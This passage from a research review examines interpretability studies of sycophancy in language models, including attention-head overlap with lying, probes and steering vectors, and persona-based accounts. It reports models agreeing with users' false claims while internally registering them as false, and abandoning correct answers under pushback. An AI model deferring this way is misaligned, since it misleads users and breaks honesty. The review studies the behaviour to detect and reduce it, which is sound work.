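3. The components that produce this reply also serve other kinds of lying.
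4. So sycophancy belongs with dishonesty.

The first two premises are enough to make the reply a lie in a thin sense. The premise about shared components is a stronger claim, and it can be tested. If it is true, a probe trained on other lies should also detect sycophantic replies, and steering a model towards truthfulness should make it give in less often. Otherwise, a lie detector trained on other material could miss sycophantic replies even if they are lies in the thin sense.

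### An opinion vector that changed answers about facts

Some of the earliest evidence comes from an experiment that Nina Panickssery (who has also published as Nina Rimsky) ran in 2023, before the work on contrastive activation addition. She took 5,000 opinion questions from an Anthropic sycophancy dataset. In one question, a computer science doctoral student says that private firms have too much influence over language research and asks whether the model agrees.

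She built a vector from these questions in the same way as in the later work, at layer 29 of 32 in the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no chat training. She then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector while the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, and GPT-4 graded the answers against the reference answers. Adding the vector lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score. With the vector added, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill someone it hit, and with the vector subtracted, it answered that the person would be fine.

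The vector came from questions with no right answer, but it also changed the model's answers to factual questions in TruthfulQA, where there is no user whose view the model could echo. Panickssery concluded that agreeing with opinions and repeating falsehoods share a cause to some extent. On her account, a model has a single picture of the world, plus information about how particular people's beliefs differ from it, and the vector moves the output towards what a person might believe. If a model instead had several unconnected pictures of the world, with none marked as the most accurate, there would be no reason for making it agree more with opinions to also make it state more falsehoods.

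A commenter suggested that the vector might instead make the model rely less on earlier text. This would also make it look less sycophantic, because the opinion questions begin with the user's self-description and end with the question. Panickssery thought this unlikely. In later experiments, she had found that the vector pointed away from activations that decode to words such as "truth" and "honesty" and towards those for "sycophancy" and "agree". Steering with it also made the model more likely to say that it would rather sound nice than be correct. These results show that the vector is related to agreement, but it could also change how the model uses context. A better reason to doubt the commenter's explanation is that TruthfulQA questions contain no user profile for the model to ignore.

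Another comment argued that many TruthfulQA questions have two prominent answers, the one people usually give and the one that is literally true, and that a vector for something unrelated, such as love and hate, might also tip a model from one to the other. This objection is harder to answer because the experiment did not include an unrelated vector as a control. The sycophancy vector also had a weaker effect on questions written to elicit sycophancy than on TruthfulQA, which is odd if it represents sycophancy. It may have moved the model between common belief and literal truth, and Marks and Tegmark could not separate the two with their truth direction either. The gain on TruthfulQA does not seem to be a general gain in accuracy, because subtracting a sycophancy vector from the 13-billion-parameter chat model lowered its MMLU score.

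### The heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the most detailed case for shared components. The study examines individual attention heads in twelve open models from five companies. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. The models have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and between 208 and 5,120 heads.

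Both main tasks use quiz questions. In the sycophancy task, the user proposes an answer ("I believe the answer to...") and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one version of the prompt and right in the other. In the task that Pandey calls factual lying, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the statement is false in one version and true in the other. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and the model doesn't have to lie in the task.

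The comparison then has three steps:

1. Record what each head writes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins.
2. Score the head by how much its average output differs between the two versions:

   importance = ‖(average output on wrong versions) − (average output on right versions)‖

3. Rank the heads separately for each task, using different quiz questions, and count how many appear near the top of both rankings.

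"Near the top" means the first K heads, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so K is 15. Its two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, while two random selections of 15 would share about one (15 × 15 / 208 ≈ 1.1). Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma 2 2B, with a median of 67%.

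In a third task, which comes closer to lying in the ordinary sense, some prompts cast the model as a dishonest assistant and tell it to assert a wrong answer, while others tell it to answer truthfully. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for sycophancy. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but it was 40% or lower in five of the seven models.

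Pandey also traced the connections between heads, because two rankings can agree even if the heads do different things in each task. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. Path patching does this for a single connection between two components. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on factual lying correlated at 0.993, and results were similar in Phi-4. Results varied more across models when Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time. The two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama 3.1 8B.

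The ablation experiments test whether the shared heads affect behaviour. Some set the heads' output to zero or replace it with its average. Others leave the heads unchanged and project out the sycophancy direction, which is the average activation when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right.

| Model | Intervention | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Zero the 13 shared heads | from 28% to 81% |
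| Qwen 3 8B | Zero the 25 shared heads | down 61 points from 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Project out the direction | from 10.5% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Replace the 57 shared heads with their average | up 3.5 points, no clear effect |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Project out the direction | up 10.5 points from 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Project out the direction | up 27 points from 3.5% |

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B hardly changed the model's accuracy on true-or-false statements, which was 69% before and 70% after. Pandey infers that the heads control deference and not knowledge. Zeroing random heads with output weights of the same size had about a sixth of the effect on sycophancy, so large outputs alone don't fully explain the result. In Mistral 7B, though, the same control had about two-thirds of the effect of zeroing the shared heads.

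Qwen 3 8B doesn't fit this account. Zeroing its shared heads made it agree far less often, the reverse of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would score the same if half the statements were true, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. In the 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads had no clear effect. Pandey suggests that large models have spare pathways that take over, which is plausible but would mean that those models don't depend on the shared heads.

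A further test trains a probe on the sycophancy prompts to distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right, then applies it to the true-or-false statements. Its AUROC on those statements was 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.85 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.84 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The first three models evidently represent a false claim in much the same way whether a user believes it or it stands alone. Pandey concludes from these tests that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway, which extends an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that late layers override the correct answer.

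In five models, agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same heads, but they wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. The absolute cosine similarity was below 0.14, whereas the sycophancy and factual directions had average similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. This is hard to reconcile with Panickssery's experiment, because if agreement on opinions has its own direction, unrelated to factual correctness, a vector built from opinions should not have affected performance on TruthfulQA. The two studies used different models, layers and prompts, so both results may be right, but the later one weakens the earlier one's support for a common cause.

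### Less sycophancy with the same heads

According to Pandey, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as the earlier Llama 3.1 70B and differs only in its later training. The newer model agreed with wrong answers in 3.5% of cases, against 39% for the older one. The number of shared heads fell from 57 to 51 of 72. Projecting out the sycophancy direction had a larger effect in the newer model, partly because a rate that starts at 3.5% has more room to rise. But the effect also grew as a share of that room, from about 17% to 28%. Pandey takes this to mean that the new training weakened the link between detecting an error and agreeing with it, but left the detection in place.

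Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Zephyr 7B, a retrained version of Mistral 7B, agrees with wrong users 3.6 times as often, yet the correlation between its rankings of heads for the two tasks is almost the same as Mistral's (0.848 against 0.846). Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. Half of the 1,000 training pairs had users who were right, so that a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, but the AUROC of the probe trained on sycophancy and tested on factual statements changed by at most 0.026 in either model.

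If sycophancy is a form of lying, these results suggest that training suppresses the lying but leaves the mechanism behind it intact. A more ordinary explanation is that a model that has learned to correct its users must still distinguish wrong claims from right ones, so the heads that do this should survive training whether or not they ever contributed to deference.

### Truth-tracking heads and deference heads

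Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, object that Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". Both of Pandey's main tasks compare prompts containing a false statement with prompts containing a true one. The comparison does not depend on how the model behaves, because the activations come from before the reply and the prompts in which the user is wrong include those where the model went on to correct the user. A head that only detected false statements would therefore rank high on both tasks. When Chen and colleagues compared prompts that state a wrong opinion with prompts that state no opinion, they found a different set of heads, earlier in the model, that carry the user's opinion.

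Chen and colleagues make the objection in one sentence, as a likelihood they didn't test, but Pandey's own controls support it. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when factual lying was replaced with another task that involves judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the task no longer involved that judgment. Removing the sycophancy direction also makes models more sycophantic, which is the opposite of what would happen if the direction produced sycophancy. In Gemma, one end of the direction favours words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". The direction seems to represent something like "this user is mistaken", which would explain why models disagree less when it is removed.

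On this reading, the study gives good evidence that models represent users' false claims as false, but much less evidence that they use shared components to lie. Even the first finding is limited, because the contrast averages over all prompts with wrong users, so it doesn't establish that the model represented a claim as false when it gave in. Gemma 2 2B also misjudged nearly a third of the true-or-false statements, so it probably agreed with some wrong answers out of ignorance.

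Newer datasets fix some of these problems. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy strictly, as agreement with a claim the model knows to be false, and keeps only facts that even its smallest model knows. It pairs a user who is right with a user who is wrong and gives both the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right." Since only the truth of the claim differs, a probe that detected false claims but not deference could classify every example correctly.

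*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) counts genuine agreement as honest, and such cases make up 29% of its honest examples. A probe that has only learned to recognise agreement will misclassify them. But every sycophantic reply in the data endorses a falsehood and every honest one states a truth, so a probe that only detects falsehood would still classify the replies correctly. To separate sycophancy from falsehood, the data would also need false answers that the user did not suggest.

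### Probes and steering when a model gives in

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, start from what the model does and not from whether the user is right. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA and then replied with a polite doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma was right both times on 31% of questions and wrong both times on 36%. On 21% it went from right to wrong, and on 11% from wrong to right. The flip rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong:

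flip rate = (right, then wrong) / (right at first)

This was 40.7% for Gemma and 51.7% for Llama.

Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream, MLP output and individual attention heads to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, a residual stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and an MLP probe reached 97.3% at around layer 10. Among the attention heads, only a small number in the middle layers produced accurate probes. The very high accuracies call for some caution because a probe could do well just by detecting differences in wording. In the example they give, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the firm reply does not.

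They then steered the model along the probes' directions at the attention heads, the MLP layers or the residual stream. They compared this with steering along random directions and with a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B: flip rate | Gemma 3 4B: second answers correct | Llama 3.2 3B: flip rate | Llama 3.2 3B: second answers correct |
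|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

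Steering the heads worked best in both models. In Llama it halved the flip rate, but steering them in a random direction achieved about a third of that reduction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model. In Gemma the reduction was only 6.3 points, and the results come without margins of error. Steering the MLP layers or the residual stream did no better than a random direction, even though probes detected sycophancy in both almost perfectly. Buchan found the same gap between reading a direction and steering with it. Steering several MLP layers at once gave worse results, and some replies broke down into repetition.

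The head vectors carried over to two other question sets with mixed success. Gemma's flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but barely changed on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's flip rate fell by five to seven points on both, but the system prompt did slightly better on MMLU.

In one example, the question was whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. When the user doubted the answer, the unsteered model apologised and switched to the Stegosaurus. The steered model also apologised, and told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me", but repeated the right answer. Here, at least, steering changed the factual content of the reply but not its deferential tone.

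Genadi and colleagues also looked at which tokens the heads attend to. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the end of the dialogue, where the user objects and the model begins to apologise. The 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole exchange. The researchers acknowledge that attention weights are only a rough guide to what a head contributes, but the pattern suggests that steering works by reducing the influence of the user's objection on the second answer.

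Li and colleagues had earlier found a truthful direction in a subset of attention heads, and steering along it makes models answer factual questions more accurately. Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma along this direction improved both its first and second answers but left the flip rate unchanged. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced flips with little effect on accuracy. If giving in were an ordinary lie, making the model more truthful should have made it give in less.

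The result is strong evidence against the lying view, but the flip rate could be hiding a modest improvement. It counts only questions the model answered correctly at first, and truthful steering increases the number of those questions. The model is presumably less confident in the added correct answers, so they may flip more easily. Something similar may have happened with the system prompt, which raised Gemma's first-answer accuracy from 52.4% to 62.8% but left the flip rate unchanged at 40.7%.

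The geometry is harder to interpret. Across heads, the cosine similarity between the sycophancy and truthful directions averaged −0.22. The negative sign fits the view that sycophancy is a form of lying, but the value would be close to −1 if sycophancy were simply the opposite of truthfulness. About 32% of the top 32 heads for one direction were also top heads for the other. Genadi and colleagues describe this as limited overlap, yet Pandey counts overlaps of 25% to 40% as evidence of shared structure. We can't settle the question from such a percentage without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance and what the heads do.

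Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format, since Li and colleagues used single questions and the flips happen in a second turn. That could explain some of it, but Pandey's own two tasks also differ in format, yet they overlapped heavily. The labels seem a better explanation. Pandey sorts prompts by whether the user is right, which is a question about truth, while Genadi and colleagues sort replies by whether the model gave in.

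### Whether truth probes catch sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) test the lying view's other prediction, that a detector trained on ordinary falsehoods should also detect sycophantic ones. Their main model is Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a true statement about fiction.

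Their sycophancy data avoid several of the problems above. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no user opinion and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert who states an answer. A case counts as sycophantic lying if the model drops its own answer for the expert's. The honest comparison uses the same question and biography, but the expert prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to match the expert's in 8.5% of cases.

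Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but on sycophantic lying their AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. They also failed on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, where saying something true breaks the instruction.

This seems to contradict Pandey, whose probes transferred between sycophancy and factual statements. Pandey attributes the difference to task-specific features that probes pick up when fitted to the full residual stream. But the probes that transferred were also fitted to the residual stream, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two studies probably measured different things. A probe that classifies users as right or wrong measures the model's assessment of someone else's claim, while Ying and colleagues measured activations on the model's own answer. Both results could hold in the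 same model if its activations mark the user's claim as false but don't mark the model's repetition of that claim the way they mark other falsehoods. Nobody has yet tested both in one experiment.

The format may also matter, since the sycophantic answers are letters chosen from a list and the probes were trained on whole sentences. But format can't explain everything, because the same probes did better on the same kind of answers in models without chat training.

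A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophantic lying, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one domain fail on another. As a toy example, suppose true factual statements differ from false ones by (4, 1), and honest answers differ from sycophantic ones by (−1, 4). A probe that uses the first difference as its direction gives the second a score of 4 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 0, so it can't separate honest answers from sycophantic ones. A probe that uses the sum of the two differences, (3, 5), separates both pairs, because it gives the factual difference a score of 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17 and the sycophantic one a score of 3 × (−1) + 5 × 4 = 17.

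But a general direction is weak evidence for a general mechanism. One vector can steer a mixture of behaviours, and the two differences here are at right angles and may be unrelated. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says.

Steering results are consistent with that suggestion. One experiment tested how strongly Llama 3.1 8B favoured the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Steering with most of the domain-specific directions increased this preference slightly. The general direction reduced it, and the sycophancy-specific direction reduced it more. The effects were small, and the questions involved no pressure from a user, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to stop a model deferring. But a direction that separates honest from sycophantic answers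 is unlikely to be a general control for honesty if steering with it makes the model worse on factual questions.

Their work also affects how to read the cosine similarities in other studies. Most of the variation in activations lies along relatively few directions, and ordinary cosine similarity gives the remaining thousands equal weight. Ying and colleagues used a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probes a and b, and with Σ for the covariance of the test data, it is

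cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the probes will usually agree. Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary one. The −0.22 that Genadi and colleagues report is an ordinary cosine similarity, so it is limited evidence about whether the two directions function the same way, and their steering results are stronger evidence.

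Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Chat training therefore seems to move the representations of sycophantic answers further from those of other falsehoods, making a detector of ordinary falsehoods less likely to detect them. In two Qwen models, the same change appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small, so the finding is less certain outside the Llama family.

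They suggest that this separation might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This remains a guess, because the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Pandey's training experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because sycophancy fell sharply in two models while the transfer between sycophancy and factual probes hardly changed. But those probes classified users as right or wrong, so the experiment may have missed a change in how the models represent their own sycophantic answers.

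## The view that sycophancy is several behaviours, or part of a persona

The studies of lying disagree partly because they cover different kinds of cases. If a model handles those cases differently, no single direction or lie detector should work for all of them.

Sycophancy may be a label for several behaviours that a model represents and controls separately. Alternatively, deference may follow from the character the model is playing. In that case, a model playing a sceptic would respond to a false claim differently from one playing an eager assistant, even if the model had no component devoted to sycophancy.

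People react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, distinguishes uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement had no clear relation to trust. But these findings concern reactions to text, and a model could produce all three behaviours in the same way.

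### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted replies by whether they match the user's claim and whether they are correct. A reply that matches the claim is genuine agreement if it is correct and sycophantic agreement if it is not. A reply that doesn't match is correct disagreement if the model rejects a false claim and incorrect disagreement if it rejects a true one. Praise varies independently of all four categories.

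The dataset included a question only if the model reliably answered it correctly. When asked neutrally, the model had to give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the best alternative and produce it in at least 80% of 50 samples. The questions were simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements adapted from Marks and Tegmark. The prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so that any praise for solving a problem as easy as 18 minus 12 would be undeserved.

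The vector for each behaviour was the difference in mean activations, at the last token, between replies that showed it and all other replies. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise vector's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In Llama 3.3 70B, classifying replies with the early-layer vectors mislabelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, compared with 749 for the late-layer vectors.

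Different directions can have the same effect, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with them. The table shows, in percentage points averaged over layers, how much each vector changed its target behaviour and the most it changed either of the other two.

| Model | Vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
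| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

These averages include layers where steering did almost nothing, so the effects at the best layers were larger. The praise results come from a narrow test, in which the model completed "you are" with an adjective and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering.

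Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out the vectors for one behaviour, taken from all nine datasets, and checked which behaviours they could still detect. Removing the sycophantic agreement vectors reduced the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is about chance. This was almost inevitable, because the detector scores activations along a vector that the projection has just removed. Genuine agreement and praise remained detectable in the later layers, mostly because their vectors had already been measured as nearly at right angles to the sycophantic agreement vectors. In a more useful check, the researchers removed the other two behaviours' vectors before steering with the third, and steering remained selective.

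The results are persuasive that sycophantic praise is a separate behaviour. A model can flatter a professor and still correct the professor's arithmetic, and the vectors suggest that it represents the two separately. It is less clear that sycophantic agreement is also a separate behaviour.

### Floors, ceilings and two signals

Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. This left little room to reduce sycophantic agreement or increase genuine agreement, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic agreement vector and subtracted the genuine agreement vector.

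The two vectors would look like separate controls even if both only changed how readily the model agrees with any claim. Agreement with true claims is already at its maximum and agreement with false claims is near zero, so adding one vector would raise agreement only with false claims, and subtracting the other would lower agreement only with true claims.

The TruthfulQA part of SycophancyEval, a benchmark of harder questions, avoids most of this problem. Without the knowledge filter, Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered this rate to 45.3%, and adding the vector raised it to 52.7%. Genuine agreement started at 6.2% and changed by at most 0.2 points in these tests. Adding the genuine agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. So steering partly separates the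 two behaviours, but the effects are small, even at a steering strength of 32, compared with at most 4 in the controlled tests.

In SYCON-Bench, users build on a false belief over several turns without asking the model to endorse it. The sycophantic agreement vector made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the user about a quarter of a turn sooner, on a scale of 0 to 5. The genuine agreement vector had one thirteenth of that effect. The two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

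The vectors may also be nearly perpendicular for a simpler reason than that they capture two separate behaviours. Suppose, as a toy example, that the model represents only whether the reply matches the user's claim, in the first coordinate, and whether the reply is true, in the second.

| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (3, 3) |
| Sycophantic agreement | (3, −3) |
| Correct disagreement | (−3, 3) |
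| Incorrect disagreement | (−3, −3) |

With equal numbers of each, the replies other than sycophantic agreement average (−1, 1), so the sycophantic agreement vector is (3, −3) − (−1, 1) = (4, −4). The same calculation gives (4, 4) for genuine agreement. The vectors are at right angles, although this model has nothing specific to either behaviour. More generally, if the match signal has strength a and the truth signal has strength t, and the two lie at right angles, then

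cosine similarity = (a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

The truth signal is about 7% as strong as the match signal when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93% as strong when the cosine is 0.07. On this account, early layers encode that the reply repeats the user's claim, and middle layers also encode whether the claim is true.

Two signals would also explain the selective steering. Adding (4, −4) pushes the model towards matching the user and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour agreement when the user is wrong, but they cancel when the user is right, so genuine agreement does not change.

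The choice of data makes this explanation more plausible. Eight of the nine datasets derive from statements in which Marks and Tegmark had already found truth directions. Since the unsteered models almost never deferred on these questions, the sycophantic replies used to build the vectors were presumably supplied to the models rather than generated by them. A vector built from such replies may capture how a model represents a false reply that agrees with the user, which may not be what causes it to produce one. Testing the sycophantic agreement vector on neutral questions would help distinguish the accounts. If the vector partly pushes the model towards falsehood, adding it should cause mistakes even when the user has expressed no view.

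### Facts and opinions

Neuropsychologists treat two mental processes as distinct if damage can impair either one and leave the other intact, a pattern called double dissociation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applied the idea to giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. If a model handles the two separately, a probe trained on one should do badly on the other, and a vector built from one should barely steer the other.

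In each conversation, a user first made a false claim or expressed a strong opinion, and an assistant corrected the claim or took a more neutral position. The user then pushed back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and for each subject type and each model, Baez and colleagues kept 500 in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't.

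| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts: AUROC on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: AUROC on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Giving in on facts: largest change with the factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
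| Giving in on opinions: largest change with the opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

Gemma seems to have one direction for both, while Llama seems to have two. Whether sycophancy is one thing therefore probably depends on the model, and a result from one model family may not hold in another.

Some of the contrast may come from wording. A classifier given only the words that appeared in the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, almost as good as the probes. In Llama it reached 0.88 and 0.84. Gemma's example replies include "absolutely right to challenge me", to a user who is wrong about the Nile, and "You're right to push back", to a user who dislikes modern museums. If Gemma apologises in the same way whatever the subject, a vector for the apology would transfer between facts and opinions. Llama's replies may just be more varied.

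Another weakness of the design is that GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first answer in every conversation, so a model that gave in was abandoning a position it hadn't taken itself. The design also lacks a knowledge filter, so some of the factual cases may reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy.

Pandey found a near-right angle between the directions for facts and opinions, which resembles the result for Llama but conflicts with the one for Gemma. However, Pandey's factual direction separated users who were wrong from users who were right, while Baez and colleagues separated replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it held firm. A model could represent a false claim and a disputed opinion differently and still give in to both in the same way.

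The dissociation is incomplete even in Llama. The factual vector changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 19 points, and this change was nearly linear in steering strength. Baez and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, so the effect could come from a shared component or from disturbing the model in general.

They then tested whether the distinction is useful in practice. Using a single vector built from both kinds of example, and keeping unclear replies below 10%, they could lower the rates in Llama to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions at best. Using separate vectors with independently adjustable strengths, they could lower them to 9% and 7%. Two adjustable strengths give many more combinations to try than one, so the best result is more likely to look good partly by luck. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the halved opinion rate, but the comparison covers only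 the model in which the two vectors already differed.

### Deference as part of a character

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested the persona view with prompts alone. They wrote descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters play each one. The models filled in a personality questionnaire as each character, which gave a score for agreeableness, and then replied to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement.

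Nine of the 13 models agreed more often when prompted to play more agreeable characters, with a correlation of up to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was −0.48. The positive correlations aren't very surprising, since describing an accommodating mediator in the prompt is close to telling the model to agree.

In nine models, the average agreement rate across characters was lower than the rate for the plain assistant, which was given no character to play. With characters, the rate fell from 36% to 5% in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 37% to 59% in Gemma 3 1B. Shah and colleagues classified replies by keywords, which may miss agreement expressed in a character's own voice, but the drop in Llama is large. In many of these models, the helpful assistant may be an unusually deferential character.

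Kelkar and colleagues tested the same idea with role vectors from a library by Lu and colleagues. Each vector is the model's average activation while it plays a role minus its average activation while it is the default assistant. No sycophancy data went into the vectors, although Kelkar and colleagues used some to choose the steering strength. They compared the vectors for three critical roles with a CAA vector built for sycophancy. The first number in each cell is the change in the log-probability advantage of the sycophantic answer, and the second is the change in how often the model preferred that answer, in percentage points.

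| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 / −8.9 | −1.97 / −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 / −9.6 | −1.82 / −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 / −8.7 | −2.27 / −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 / −9.3 | −1.70 / −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 / +3.0 | −0.76 / −1.6 |

Measured by log-probabilities, the three critical roles recovered 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, but the order reverses for the sycophancy rate. The roles lowered that rate by an average of 9.2 points in Gemma, slightly more than CAA did, and by 13.0 points in Qwen, or 62% of CAA's reduction. Much of the shortfall in Qwen came from the judge role, which weakened the model's preference for sycophantic answers but did not often reverse it. The Gemma results are better evidence because random vectors also affected Qwen.

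A vector for scepticism might reduce sycophancy by making a model dispute everything. Kelkar and colleagues tested this in Qwen with 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. With the Skeptic or Judge vector added, the model gave the correct fact every time. An earlier abstract of the paper presented this as an advantage over CAA. The current version withdraws the comparison, because CAA also scored 16 out of 16 once an AI reviewer graded the content of the replies. The first scorer had looked for keywords and counted a plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. Eight true claims are too few to rule out a modest rise in needless disagreement.

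If deference came from character, agreeable roles should make a model more sycophantic. In Gemma, the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors raised the log-probability measure by an average of only 0.03. The Qwen results provide almost no evidence because the model already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, the Pacifist vector made it just repeat itself, and the other two vectors were applied at strengths that steered it away from their roles.

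The missing increase doesn't refute the persona view if the default assistant is already close to an agreeable character. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) provide some support for this in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave Gemma 2 9B system prompts for three sycophantic characters: one who agrees out of warmth, one who wants approval and one who avoids conflict. The nearest neighbours of the unprompted model's activations came from the conflict-avoiding character 85% of the time. But the text of its replies was most often closest to the approval-seeking character, so the character it most resembles depends on whether one compares activations or text.

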